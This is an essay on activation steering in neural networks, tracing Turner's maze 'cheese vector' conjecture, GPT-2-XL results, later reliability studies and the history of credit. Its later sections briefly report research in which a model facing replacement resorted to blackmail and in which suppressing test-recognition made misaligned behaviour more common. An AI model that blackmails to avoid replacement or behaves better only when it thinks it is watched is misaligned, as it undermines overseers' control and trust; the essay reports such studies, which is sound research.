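The conjecture can be read as claims of very different strength. The weakest is that some vector made by subtracting activations changes some of a model's outputs in the intended way, and a single convincing example is enough to prove it.

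The strong form of the conjecture is that simple activation arithmetic can deeply change a range of a model's properties. A deep change would affect more than tone or topic. It would alter what the model tries to do in many situations, including ones unlike the prompts used to compute the vector. The simplicity requirement rules out vectors that need long training or search.

Both forms of the conjecture are claims only about what is possible, so a long list of failed vectors refutes neither. But anyone who wants to rely on steering for safety needs to know how often it fails, and the conjecture includes no failure rate.

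In his post on the top-right vector, Turner illustrated the strong form with a person watching television at home, once with the smell of a donut and once without. If someone could record the difference in neural activity and add it to the person's brain at work the next day, the person would want donuts. Turner conceded that brain states probably can't be subtracted in any strict sense. He defined "wanting" something as being influenced, in some contexts, to steer towards it.

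With such a broad definition, an edited value can be hard to distinguish from an edited perception, as it was with the cheese vector. A commenter suggested that the top-right vector makes the mouse see a path to the corner without changing its values. In the commenter's simplified picture, the mouse maximizes the sum of its x and y coordinates, plus 10 if it finds the cheese. An apparent path to the extreme corner raises the x + y it expects to reach, so it goes there.

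A niceness vector would be ambiguous in the same way. It might make a model care more about being kind, or merely make it treat the current conversation as friendly.

Tristan Hume suggested a test of whether steering can change more than tone. An experimenter tells a capable model to keep a secret unless the user gives a password, and checks that it does. The experimenter then looks for an "I can't keep secrets" vector that makes the model reveal the secret in a range of situations. Turner gave a 65 per cent chance that a competent team could do this within eight months. Success would show that a vector can override an instruction, but the model's values may not have changed.

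### Forecasts before the language-model results

Turner had written down probabilities early in the maze project, and he revised them twice in March 2023:

| Claim | Early in the project | March 4 | March 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as an earlier, more elaborate edit that hid buzzsaws from a game-playing agent | 70% | 40% | 60% |
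| It can quickly remove or modify a language model's values | 60% | 35% | 65% |

Turner lowered the figure for language models because a few other vectors had failed in the maze network. He raised it again after further results and learning of related work. His confidence about language models fell and rose by about 30 percentage points, largely because of results from that one small network. In the later post, he wrote that he had now shared the evidence behind these numbers, including the top-right vector.

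The 65 per cent figure was also for a weaker claim than the strong form of the conjecture. Turner wrote that he was ambivalent about strong versions, and that even if the third claim was true, whether the method worked well, deeply or reliably was "another question entirely".

Turner ended the top-right post with a set of questions for readers about language models. His team had already done some preliminary work on GPT-2 and would judge the answers itself. Three readers' predictions appear below beside what the team reported in May about GPT-2-XL:

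| Question | Readers' predictions | What the team reported |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work for at least one vector? | 85%, 90%, 95% | Yes |
| Does it work better in larger models? | 55%, 75%, 55% | No systematic comparison |
| If edits work well, can one combine them? | 70%, 80%, 60% | Sometimes, in brief tests |
| If edits work at all, are they hard to make without substantial damage? | 50%, 25%, 25% | No for the wedding vector, at suitable settings |
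| Will there be a truth-telling vector? | 50%, 25% | None among the demonstrations |
| A love vector? | 70% | Yes |
| A vector for accepting death? | 70% | A demonstration with mixed results |
| A French-speaking vector? | 95% | No |

The team tested combined vectors by adding the "Love" vector and a wedding vector in the same forward pass, and each affected the prompt it suited. With the vector for wanting to die, GPT-2-XL wrote that death was an inevitable part of life, then advised the reader to accept their "fate as an immortal being".

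The most confident prediction about a particular vector, 95 per cent for French, was wrong. A reader who gave truth-telling 50 per cent expected it to be harder than the others. That reader thought one could find vectors against fiction or conspiracy theories, but doubted that adding them together would make a model more truthful where it was untruthful for other reasons. A vector can suppress one kind of falsehood without making the model honest, and this objection applies to the strong form of the conjecture in general.

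Another reader set up prediction markets on the questions. Turner had decided against doing so himself, partly because visible odds would influence later readers.

### The argument and its three conditions

In the May post on GPT-2-XL, Turner set out conditions that he considered sufficient for an added vector to make a model strongly helpful:

1. The model's weights already contain circuitry for being helpful.
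2. There is a direction in the space of activations that engages this circuitry more strongly when added, without much interference with the model's other abilities.
3. There is a pair of inputs whose activations differ mainly along that direction.

In symbols, let f(x) be the activations that the early layers compute from input x, and let g be the computation in the remaining layers. The second condition is that for some direction d, and for many different inputs x, g(f(x) + c·d) is more helpful than g(f(x)) and otherwise about as good. The third is that for some inputs x₊ and x₋, f(x₊) − f(x₋) is approximately a multiple of d, so subtraction recovers the direction without any training.

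Turner expected the second condition to hold because of shard theory, a theory he had helped develop about how trained agents make decisions. According to the theory, training usually gives an agent many partial influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than a single overarching goal. Each shard becomes active in the contexts where training rewarded it. The mouse would have something like a cheese shard and a corner shard.

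Julian Schulz explained how the conjecture follows from this picture. An agent's weights store its general behaviour, while its activations contain information about its present situation. If the agent has several shards, its present situation includes which shard is in control, so the activations must contain that information too. An experimenter can therefore change which shard is in control by changing the activations, without changing the weights. Schulz added that it might be harder to steer an agent towards a goal for which it has no shard.

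The argument makes editing plausible, but the activations could contain information about the active goal without encoding it along one direction that works for every input. That information could take a different form in each context, or be mixed with information about the context. In shard theory, shards respond to context, which is arguably a reason to expect some of this mixing.

If the conditions hold, the inputs need not fully show the desired property. Turner imagined a person who never wants to be nice but is slightly less opposed to it in one situation than in another. The difference between the two states might still point towards niceness, and a large coefficient could make up for its small size. That would be very useful for a model that is always somewhat deceptive, since an experimenter could never record it in an honest state. But a large coefficient also multiplies every irrelevant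 difference between the two situations, and using one assumes that the direction keeps its meaning far from the recorded activations. The maze network's behaviour broke down when Turner multiplied the top-right vector by 20.

Turner was also excited about combining vectors. If n vectors don't interfere with one another, including or omitting each one gives 2ⁿ configurations, and applying each at one of five strengths gives 5ⁿ, or about 9.8 million for ten vectors. But his tests had checked for interference between only a couple of vectors at a time.

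Turner thought the third of the three conditions posed the main practical problem, because researchers wouldn't know which pair of inputs to use. Later evidence suggests that the second condition also causes difficulties.

### Whether the circuitry is there

Turner concluded from the first condition that activation addition could not fully replace training with human feedback, even if everything else went well, because something has to put the helpful circuitry into the model. The failed search for a French vector may be an example of this limit, because GPT-2 was already weak in French.

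Larger models clearly do have the circuitry for many traits, including some that their developers tried to train away. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. For each trait, another language model wrote a set of questions and pairs of opposing system prompts, such as instructions to be malicious and instructions to be helpful. The models answered the questions under both kinds of prompt. The trait's vector was the mean activation for answers that showed the trait minus the mean for answers that didn't. Adding the vector for evil to an ordinary chat model made it give malicious answers.

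This recipe starts from the model's behaviour under prompts that bring out a trait, so it can only find traits that a prompt can already bring out. It therefore confirms the first condition for those traits, but provides little evidence about whether a vector could reach values that no prompt reveals.

### How often a vector pushes the wrong way

Most early demonstrations reported average effects or selected examples. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues instead measured the effect on each input. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets of two-option questions, most about a model's personality or its attitudes to AI risk. They tested Llama 2 Chat, with 7 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 Chat, with 14 billion, steering each model at the layer that worked best.

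Their basic measure is a difference in logits, the scores that a model computes for possible tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

m = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

If only these two answers are considered, the answer that shows the behaviour has a probability of about 27 per cent when m = −1 and about 73 per cent when m = 1. Tan and colleagues calculated m with coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line through the results, and called its slope steerability. A slope of 1 means that raising the coefficient by one raises m by one, and a negative slope means that adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

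The average slope can be positive even when many individual slopes are negative. If four questions have slopes of 3, 2, −0.5 and −0.5, the mean is 1, yet the vector has the wrong effect on half of them. The measured slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

A negative slope doesn't always mean that the model changes its answer, and some small negative slopes might be noise around zero. But noise can't easily explain all of them, because in some of the hard-to-steer datasets, such as the one on preferring immediate reward, the slopes formed two separate clusters. The same vector seemed to affect two groups of questions differently.

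The format of the answers was part of the explanation, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the data between A and B, and between "Yes" and "No" where that applied. Steering worked better for accepting correction when the intended answer was B, and for a self-awareness dataset when it was A. In the datasets with yes-or-no answers, steering towards "Yes" was generally easier.

Balancing removes the average difference between the letters from the vector, but it can't make the later layers respond to the vector the same way regardless of the letter in the prompt. Correcting for a model's general bias toward one letter doesn't help either, because the problem is how much the vector changes the answer. On many datasets, these formats left much of the variation unexplained.

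Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. The researchers suggest that the datasets may have been too small or poor in quality, that the model may not represent the behaviour along a direction, or that the model may represent what people call one behaviour as several. Only the last two explanations would count against the conjecture's second condition. The two models differ in size, design and training data, yet they tended to find the same datasets easy or difficult to steer. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from the concept or its questions than from something peculiar to one model.

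These results come from multiple-choice answers, and Rimsky and colleagues had found that steering can affect those differently from free text. Tan and colleagues also added the vector only at the last token, whereas Rimsky and colleagues added it at every position after the prompt. The exact failure rates may therefore not apply to ordinary conversation, but the variation between inputs is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use one vector for all of them.

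### Whether a vector survives a change of prompt

A deep change in a model's values should last when the instructions change. Tan and colleagues tested this by telling the model, in the system prompt or the user's message, to show more or less of a behaviour. In some tests, they extracted the steering vector from plain questions and applied it to prompts where the user asked for the behaviour or its opposite. In others, they extracted it from prompts whose system message encouraged the behaviour and applied it to prompts where the user discouraged it, or the reverse.

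They compared each transferred vector with one made for the new setting:

relative steerability = slope with the transferred vector / slope with a vector made in the new setting

If the transferred vector gives a slope of 0.6 and the native one gives 0.8, the ratio is 0.75. Vectors that worked well in their original setting usually worked in the new ones too. But on average they worked less well, especially in Qwen, and for several concepts they failed under reasonable changes to the prompt.

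Steering vectors transferred better between settings when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both. Tan and colleagues point out that this is a problem in practice, because developers would mostly want a vector to produce behaviour that the model does not normally show. The result also weakens the argument for amplifying a trace of niceness in an unfriendly model, because the vector would have to work in settings very different from the one it was made in.

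### When contrast pairs point in different directions

The third condition asks for inputs that isolate the right direction. Averaging over many pairs helps, but only if the pairs share a direction to begin with. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures this by calculating how closely each pair's difference lines up with the average of all of them. For differences d₁ to d_N with average v, the score is

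(cos(d₁, v) + … + cos(d_N, v)) / N

where cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the average (3, 0) and a score of about 0.95. The differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the average (0.5, 0.5) and a score of only about 0.71. In the second case, the average lies between two unrelated directions and represents neither very well.

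A high score again predicts success, and the same study finds that steering also tends to work better when the activations for the two kinds of answer form clearly separate clusters. Researchers can check both before steering the model, which could save time on vectors that are unlikely to work. These are statistical tendencies, so a good score doesn't guarantee success on a particular input.

Different prompts can also produce different vectors for the same behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested seven ways of writing the contrast pairs. All seven had a positive effect on average, though the effect varied widely across inputs, and none was clearly best. But the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions. If the behaviour had a single direction and the pairs isolated it, the vectors should have been nearly parallel. Each vector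 probably contained some of the behaviour and some of its own prompt format.

For some concepts, a single direction can't be enough. Goodfire's *Manifold Steering* asked Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday, and found that the model's internal representations of the days form a circle. A simpler circle of four seasons shows why adding a fixed vector fails. If spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), the step from spring to summer is (−1, 1). Adding that step to autumn gives (−2, 1), which is far from winter and well outside the circle, so moving forward one season requires a different vector at each point.

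Nobody has shown that honesty or kindness is curved in this way. But Turner asked in 2023 whether the region of usual activations "matters at all", and the example shows that it does for some concepts. Several newer methods try to keep their edits within that region.

### Steering against prompting and finetuning

Turner gave several reasons to hope that steering could do things other methods could not. Finetuning a model to write nice-sounding words might teach it only to produce those words, whereas a steering vector might activate whatever makes the model nice. Prompts take up context space, and a word is either in the prompt or not, while a vector's coefficient can take any value. *ActAdd Steering Language Models without Optimization*, a summary of the August 2023 preprint, added that the method should scale naturally with model size, since it uses only forward passes.

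The best-known comparison since then was unfavourable to simple vectors. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in one of 500 concepts. Another language model gave each answer between 0 and 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

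score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

with a score of 0 if any part is 0. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, while a fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. This prevents a method from doing well by repeating the concept endlessly or by ignoring it.

Averaged over models and layers, prompting scored about 0.89, a vector trained for the task with a method the researchers introduced scored about 0.54, and a plain difference of mean activations scored about 0.24. Methods that finetuned the model generally scored between prompting and the vectors.

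The prompts were also better than the single word "weddings" that Turner and colleagues had used in GPT-2-XL, because a language model wrote them for each concept. Against these stronger prompts, steering's apparent advantage in the wedding experiment did not carry over to this benchmark. But most of the 500 concepts were topics or features of text, so the ranking might be different for traits such as honesty. In a follow-up, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), some of the same researchers trained vectors with a better objective and came much closer to the performance of prompting. When the task was to suppress a concept, their vectors also resisted prompt-based attacks that defeated written instructions, so steering might have an advantage where prompts fail.

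After joining Google DeepMind, Turner helped test steering on a much larger system, described in *Steering Gemini with BIDPO* (Turner, Kurzeja and colleagues, 2025). BIDPO trains a vector on pairs of answers, so that adding it makes the model favour one answer and subtracting it makes the model favour the other. In the first version of Gemini 1.5, such vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10 per cent and left the model's other abilities mostly intact. Prompting was much more effective in the second version. The vectors no longer beat it, and the team ended the project.

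This is a mixed result for the conjecture. The vectors made a large commercial model more truthful on a test, the kind of change Turner had hoped for. But they came from an optimization procedure, which fits poorly with the conjecture's condition that the method be simple, and a written instruction eventually did as well or better. Steering adds less to a model that has become better at following instructions, at least as long as the model cooperates. It would be more valuable for a model that only pretends to follow instructions, but a comparison on TruthfulQA doesn't test that case.

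Related methods have had similar trouble. Function vectors and task vectors, which insert activations taken from worked examples, give very uneven results across model families and sizes.

### What developers use steering for

Developers use steering in research to find out what a model's internal representations do and to test models under conditions that a prompt can't create, but steering has not replaced prompting for controlling models.

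Chen and colleagues used their persona vectors partly to measure the effects of finetuning. Across various datasets, the shift in activations along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the finetuned model showed, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. Subtracting the vector after finetuning reduced the unwanted trait, but stronger steering lowered scores on MMLU. Adding the vector during finetuning, which they call preventative steering, worked better. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training built less of it into the weights, and the researchers removed the vector afterwards. However, this method involves retraining, so it goes beyond the activation arithmetic described in the conjecture.

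Anthropic has also steered models in safety tests, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report released with the model, researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognizing artificial situations. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour then became more common. A prompt would be unlikely to achieve the same effect, because telling a model that it is not in a test may make it more likely to treat the situation as one. The suppression may also have disrupted the model in other ways, which could explain some of the misbehaviour.

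Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) comes closer to the original idea of a niceness vector. The researchers computed vectors for emotion words from stories about characters who felt those emotions, then used them to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, an early version of the model received information that a company planned to replace it, along with a secret about the person responsible. The model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a "desperate" vector increased the blackmail rate, and adding a "calm" vector reduced it.

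The blackmail result is some of the better evidence that simple vectors can affect more than style, because blackmail is relevant to alignment and the vectors were made by averaging activations from stories rather than by training on blackmail. The result is also compatible with the view that the vectors change how the model interprets its situation. A calm model may have the same goals as a desperate one but see less need to act.

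*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, tries to make steering less disruptive by applying it only when needed. In three open models, the researchers found a direction that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters the model can play. They measured how far the activations h extend along this direction v, scaled to length 1, and set a minimum τ for that amount. If it falls below the minimum, the intervention adds just enough of v to restore it:

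h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v)·v

If τ is 2, activations with h·v = 5 stay as they are, while those with h·v = 0.5 have 1.5 times v added. Unlike the 2023 methods, the formula adds an amount that depends on the input, which deals with some of the variation that Tan and colleagues found. When users tried to draw the models into harmful behaviour by having them play a character, the method reduced harmful answers by roughly half with little loss of general ability, though the remaining half is still a lot.

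### Which form the evidence supports

In a 2024 note on the original maze post, Turner wrote that the conjecture "seems true", pointing to the results on GPT-2-XL and Llama 2. He called it his most successful prediction ever and recalled that colleagues had been incredulous when he first saw what the cheese vector implied for language models.

The weak form of the conjecture is true, and Turner deserves credit for predicting it on so little evidence. Later results also support something stronger. Vectors made by subtracting average activations can shift a range of alignment-relevant properties in models from several developers: sycophancy, acceptance of correction, malicious behaviour and even a tendency to blackmail.

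The evidence that activation arithmetic can deeply change a model's values is much weaker. Researchers have mostly measured the average change in answers to particular kinds of question, and when Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs, the effect was often small or reversed. Changing the prompt could weaken it further. Improved methods have reduced some of these problems, but usually by adding training or rules about when to intervene, which makes them less simple. Deep changes might still be possible with untested methods or models. The results so far support the claim that simple arithmetic can make a model more or less likely to act in certain ways, but nobody has shown that it reliably changes what the model values.

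## Earlier and independent origins of steering

Turner's conjecture had support beyond the few mazes in which he first saw the mouse ignore its cheese. Researchers had been doing arithmetic on vectors from neural networks since 2013, and some had already steered GPT-2 by changing its activations. This earlier work bears on who was first. Where the maze team got its idea and whether steering would have reached language models without the mouse are separate questions.

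### Arithmetic on words and faces

A network that learns to predict words gives each word its own list of numbers. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Mikolov, Yih and Zweig used these lists to solve analogies. To find the word that relates to "woman" as "king" relates to "man", they computed

king − man + woman

and looked for the word whose vector pointed in the most similar direction, which was "queen". Suppose the first number stands for royalty and the second for maleness. Then "king" is (1, 1), "man" is (0, 1) and "woman" is (0, 0), and the sum is (1, 0), a royal woman. Real word vectors are much messier. On the researchers' grammatical analogies, such as "good" to "better", the method was right a little under 40 per cent of the time.

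Mikolov and his co-authors effectively used "king" and "man" as a contrast pair, but word vectors are weights rather than activations. They also only looked up the word nearest to the result of their vector arithmetic, and didn't put that result back into a network to change its output.

Researchers steered image generators with vector arithmetic years before the work on maze-solving policies. An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Radford, Metz and Chintala described a generator of faces in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015). They took the latent vectors of smiling women, subtracted those of women with neutral expressions and added those of neutral men, and the generator drew smiling men. Using one picture of each kind gave unstable results, so they averaged the latent vectors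 of three. Contrastive activation addition later averaged over many pairs of prompts instead of using a single pair, for much the same reason.

Tom White's *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) computed a "smile vector" from labelled photographs of celebrities, as the average latent vector for smiling faces minus the average for the rest. In his first attempt, removing a smile also made the face more masculine, because more of the women than the men in the collection were smiling. White fixed this by balancing the sexes before averaging. Rimsky solved the same kind of problem by randomizing which letter labelled which answer.

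The GPT-2-XL researchers reproduced one of White's pictures as a precedent. But a latent vector is the generator's input, and training teaches the generator to draw a plausible picture from any typical latent vector. Nobody had trained GPT-2 or the maze network to accept changes to their activations partway through a computation.

### Steering GPT-2 before 2023

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2020) changed GPT-2's activations to control the topic or sentiment of its text. The method needs a separate way to score text, either a list of words on the topic or a small classifier. Before each new token, it calculates which changes to the stored activations for earlier tokens would raise the score. It makes these changes in several small steps, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's usual predictions, and then picks the token.

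This fits the definition of activation steering, since the weights stay fixed. But the program must compute a new change for every token, which is slow and leaves no reusable vector.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters came much closer in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). For a given sentence, they used gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, to find a vector that would make GPT-2 write that sentence when added to its activations. It worked almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the target. They then did arithmetic on the vectors to turn negative reviews into positive ones:

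z′ = z + λ·(z₊ − z₋)

Here z is the vector for the original review, z₊ and z₋ are the average vectors for positive and negative reviews, and λ is a coefficient. The formula adds a scaled difference between averages to a language model's activations, a year before the GPT-2-XL post. The main difference from the post is how the vectors are obtained. Each of the earlier vectors required its own optimization and reproduced a particular sentence, whereas "Love" minus "Hate" takes two forward passes and changes whatever the model writes next.

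### Edits to networks that play games

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied an agent that plays CoinRun, another Procgen game, by running towards a coin past buzzsaws and enemies. They measured how much different parts of the activations contributed to the network's estimate of future reward, and grouped the channels into a few features, some of which responded to particular hazards. They could then make small edits that blinded the agent to one kind of object.

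If Grietzer was right that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese, the two results are very similar. Mini and colleagues acknowledged the similarity in March 2023, and noted that the CoinRun edits came from optimization while theirs were designed by hand. Turner had used the buzzsaw edit as a point of comparison in his forecasts, so he knew about it early in the project.

Another precedent is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board. A probe, which is a small trained classifier, could recover the contents of each square from the transformer's activations. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, and let the forward pass continue. The transformer mostly predicted moves that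 would be legal on the altered board.

The Othello probes were nonlinear, so the edit was more complicated than adding a vector. In March 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda showed that a linear probe was enough if it labelled pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white. Moving the activations along the probe's direction could then change the network's predictions. Nanda, who was outside the maze team, was thus steering a transformer with simple arithmetic, although the direction came from training a probe.

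### What the GPT-2-XL team claimed as new

In the May 2023 post, Turner and colleagues acknowledged that others had steered language models by adding vectors. Turner had found two such papers, from 2022 and 2023. The team claimed to be the first to do it without using optimization to find the vectors, and said that avoiding optimization gave researchers much faster feedback.

None of the work described so far contradicts that claim, but *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) comes close. Its method adds vectors to a language model's residual stream, and finding those vectors takes no optimization beyond the model's original training. The feed-forward part of a transformer layer adds up many fixed vectors stored in its weights, scaling each by an amount that depends on the input. Geva and colleagues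 looked at which words each vector makes more likely. They hand-picked some that promoted safe or polite language, scaled them up while GPT-2 was writing, and cut its toxicity by almost half.

| Work | Does it change a language model's activations? | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Word analogies (2013) | No | Subtracting word vectors |
| Smile vector (2016) | No, it changes an image generator's input | Average difference between groups of pictures |
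| Plug and Play (2020) | Yes | Optimization at every token |
| Subramani and co-authors (2022) | Yes | Optimization for every sentence, then average differences |
| Geva and colleagues (2022) | Yes | Choosing by hand among vectors in the weights |
| Activation addition (2023) | Yes | Subtracting activations for two prompts |

Another technique with no optimization was also in use. To find out which parts of a language model matter, researchers copy activations from one prompt into a run on another, as the maze team did when it resampled channels. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) did this with GPT-2. Copying is a special case of adding a difference. If the model is running on the second prompt of a pair, with activations h₋, then

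h₋ + 1·(h₊ − h₋) = h₊

and the addition puts the first prompt's activations in their place. Activation addition goes further because it applies the same difference to unrelated prompts and multiplies it by a coefficient.

The claim therefore holds if it means computing a steering vector by subtracting activations for different prompts, but it is too broad if it covers every way of steering a language model without optimization. The team added a simpler method, which mattered in practice because anyone could try a new pair of prompts in minutes.

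Some commenters thought the closest relative was *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022). *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* describes finetuning a model on a task and subtracting the old weights from the new ones. Adding the difference to a model strengthens the skill, and subtracting it weakens the skill. For example, subtracting the difference learned from toxic text makes a model less toxic. Turner, who had already called this a "dual" of the maze technique in March, replied that it still requires finetuning, and that people had studied finetuning far more than changes to activations.

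### The "truth vector" and the idea for the cheese vector

Mini and colleagues say that "truth vector" work inspired Turner to take the difference between activations with and without cheese. They do not describe that work further, but the most likely candidate is *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues. It first appeared in December 2022, about a month before Turner tried the cheese vector.

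Burns and colleagues wanted to know what a language model internally represents as true, even when its output is false. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters can't detect. Their solution starts from contrast pairs. They turn a question into two statements, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", run the model on both and record its activations. After removing the average difference between the two kinds of ending, they train a probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. The probe never sees the right answers. It learns by making this quantity small:

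(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first part penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, since exactly one of the statements should be true. The second penalizes indecision. The total penalty is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9.

Burns explained the motivation in more detail in a forum post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. He argued that methods without human labels will scale better as models improve, and that deep learning has special structure that alignment researchers can exploit. Later analysis suggested that most of the method's performance came from the contrast pairs, because simpler statistics on the differences within pairs did nearly as well as the trained probe. Researchers still dispute whether such probes find truth.

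Like the cheese vector, Burns and colleagues' method compares activations for two inputs that differ in one respect. They used the comparison to read information from a model, whereas Turner used the raw difference to change what a network did.

If this is the work that inspired Turner, the idea went from language models to the maze network and back. In that case, the team tested a borrowed idea on the mouse, and its own contribution was the change from reading to editing. Whichever work it was, the team drew on language-model research. Learning about related work was one reason Turner raised his forecast for language models in March. He seems to have found some of the earlier work only after the cheese vector had succeeded, which fits the team's stated preference for quick experiments over literature reviews.

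### A second group, by way of Othello

In June 2023, less than a month after the GPT-2-XL post, Li, Patel and colleagues published a very similar method in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They wanted language models to give more truthful answers.

The attention part of each transformer layer consists of several heads, which copy different information between tokens. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and kept the heads where the probes did best. While the model wrote, they shifted the output x of each chosen head:

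x′ = x + α·σ·θ

Here θ is a direction of length 1, σ is how much the head's activations usually vary along it, and α sets the strength. With σ = 0.2 and α = 10, the shift has length 2. The researchers compared several choices of θ, including one found with Burns's method. The best was the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones.

The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent for Alpaca, a version of Meta's first LLaMA finetuned to follow instructions. Stronger shifts made the answers less helpful, so users have to balance truthfulness against helpfulness. This was a much stronger demonstration than "Love" minus "Hate" because it used a standard test instead of selected examples. The method also used an averaged difference about six months before the paper on contrastive activation addition. But it needed labelled answers and a probe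 for every head, which made it harder to apply to a new property.

"Inference-Time Intervention" cites the GPT-2-XL post, so its researchers knew about Turner's result before they published. The post is unlikely to have prompted the project, though, because the paper appeared so soon afterward, and Turner calls the work concurrent. Kenneth Li and three of his four co-authors had already trained probes and edited activations to change a model's predictions in their work on the Othello network. Their work on steering language models therefore also grew out of research on a game, but that game was Othello rather than the maze.

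Representation engineering, introduced by Andy Zou and colleagues in October 2023, is weaker evidence that steering would have been developed anyway, because it appeared after both methods. It combines reading a property from activations with changing it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI* describes a test in which a model truthfully reports a grade of D−, but the detector shows a slight sign of dishonesty. The model had given "D" a probability of 39.8 per cent and "C" 37.3 per cent, so it had nearly claimed a better grade. Adding the honesty vector made the model more honest, and subtracting it made the model lie more.

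### The dispute over credit

In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner responded in a comment on the original maze post that he wanted to "claim the points" he had earned. He wrote that people under-cited the maze paper and the GPT-2 work, and asked them to cite both. In his 2024 note on the post, he wrote that his work and Li's concurrent work grew into a small research field that includes representation engineering.

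Golden Gate Claude supports his prediction that changing activations would become important, but it is less clearly a descendant of his method of subtracting one prompt's activations from another's. It owes more to work on sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to split a model's activations into many separate features. Anthropic used one to find the direction for the bridge and then held that feature at a high value.

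Turner has a point about citations of the maze paper. AxBench cites seven papers on steering with fixed vectors, including Turner's on GPT-2, Li's and Rimsky's, but not the one on mazes. That omission is understandable in a paper about language models. The way the team published probably also contributed. The GPT-2 results were available only as a forum post until August 2023, and a reader at DeepMind reported that people in a reading group there were confused about why the results weren't on a preprint server. The maze paper appeared in October, four months after Li's.

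Some later accounts give the maze work too much credit. According to the study of the Heist agent, the maze work led to the discovery that activation steering is effective in language models. This fairly describes how Turner's team reached that finding, but as a history of the field it omits Subramani and his co-authors, who had steered GPT-2 with vectors in 2022, and Li's separate route.

### Whether the maze was needed

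Most of what steering required existed by the end of 2022. Image researchers had averaged differences and corrected them for unwanted correlations, Subramani and his co-authors had added vectors to GPT-2, and Burns and colleagues had drawn attention to contrast pairs. Li's group used average differences to steer a language model within weeks of the GPT-2-XL post. The field would probably have arrived at the technique soon anyway.

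But the simple version, subtracting one prompt's activations from another's, wasn't obvious at the time. Apparently nobody published a vector made this way in the year or so between Subramani's paper and the GPT-2-XL post. When the GPT-2-XL results came out, one commenter called them the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen, but later judged training with human feedback more impressive for what it gets systems to do.

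The maze experiments mattered most to Turner's own team. Seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes gave him enough confidence to try something similar in GPT-2, when others with access to the same literature had not. Without the maze experiments, the two-prompt recipe might have appeared some months later, or later still as a simplification of Li's method. Averaged vectors would probably have arrived at about the same time, since Li's group had already found them by June 2023.

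## What carried over and what changed

Researchers who take a method from one system to another may bring along four different things:

- a procedure, meaning the steps they follow
- an observed regularity, meaning a pattern in the results
- an explanation of why the pattern occurs
- confidence that a new experiment is worth trying

Any of these can carry over without the others. A procedure may work in a second system for reasons unrelated to the first, and a hunch may prove right even if the details behind it don't hold.

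### The procedure

The procedure carried over from the mouse to GPT-2-XL almost unchanged. Two pictures of a maze have the same size and layout, so each activation in one has an obvious counterpart in the other, but prompts vary in length. The experimenter therefore also has to pad the shorter prompt and choose where in the user's text to start the addition. The algorithm in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* has a separate setting for the starting position, a, which Turner and colleagues fixed at 1, the first token after the opening marker.

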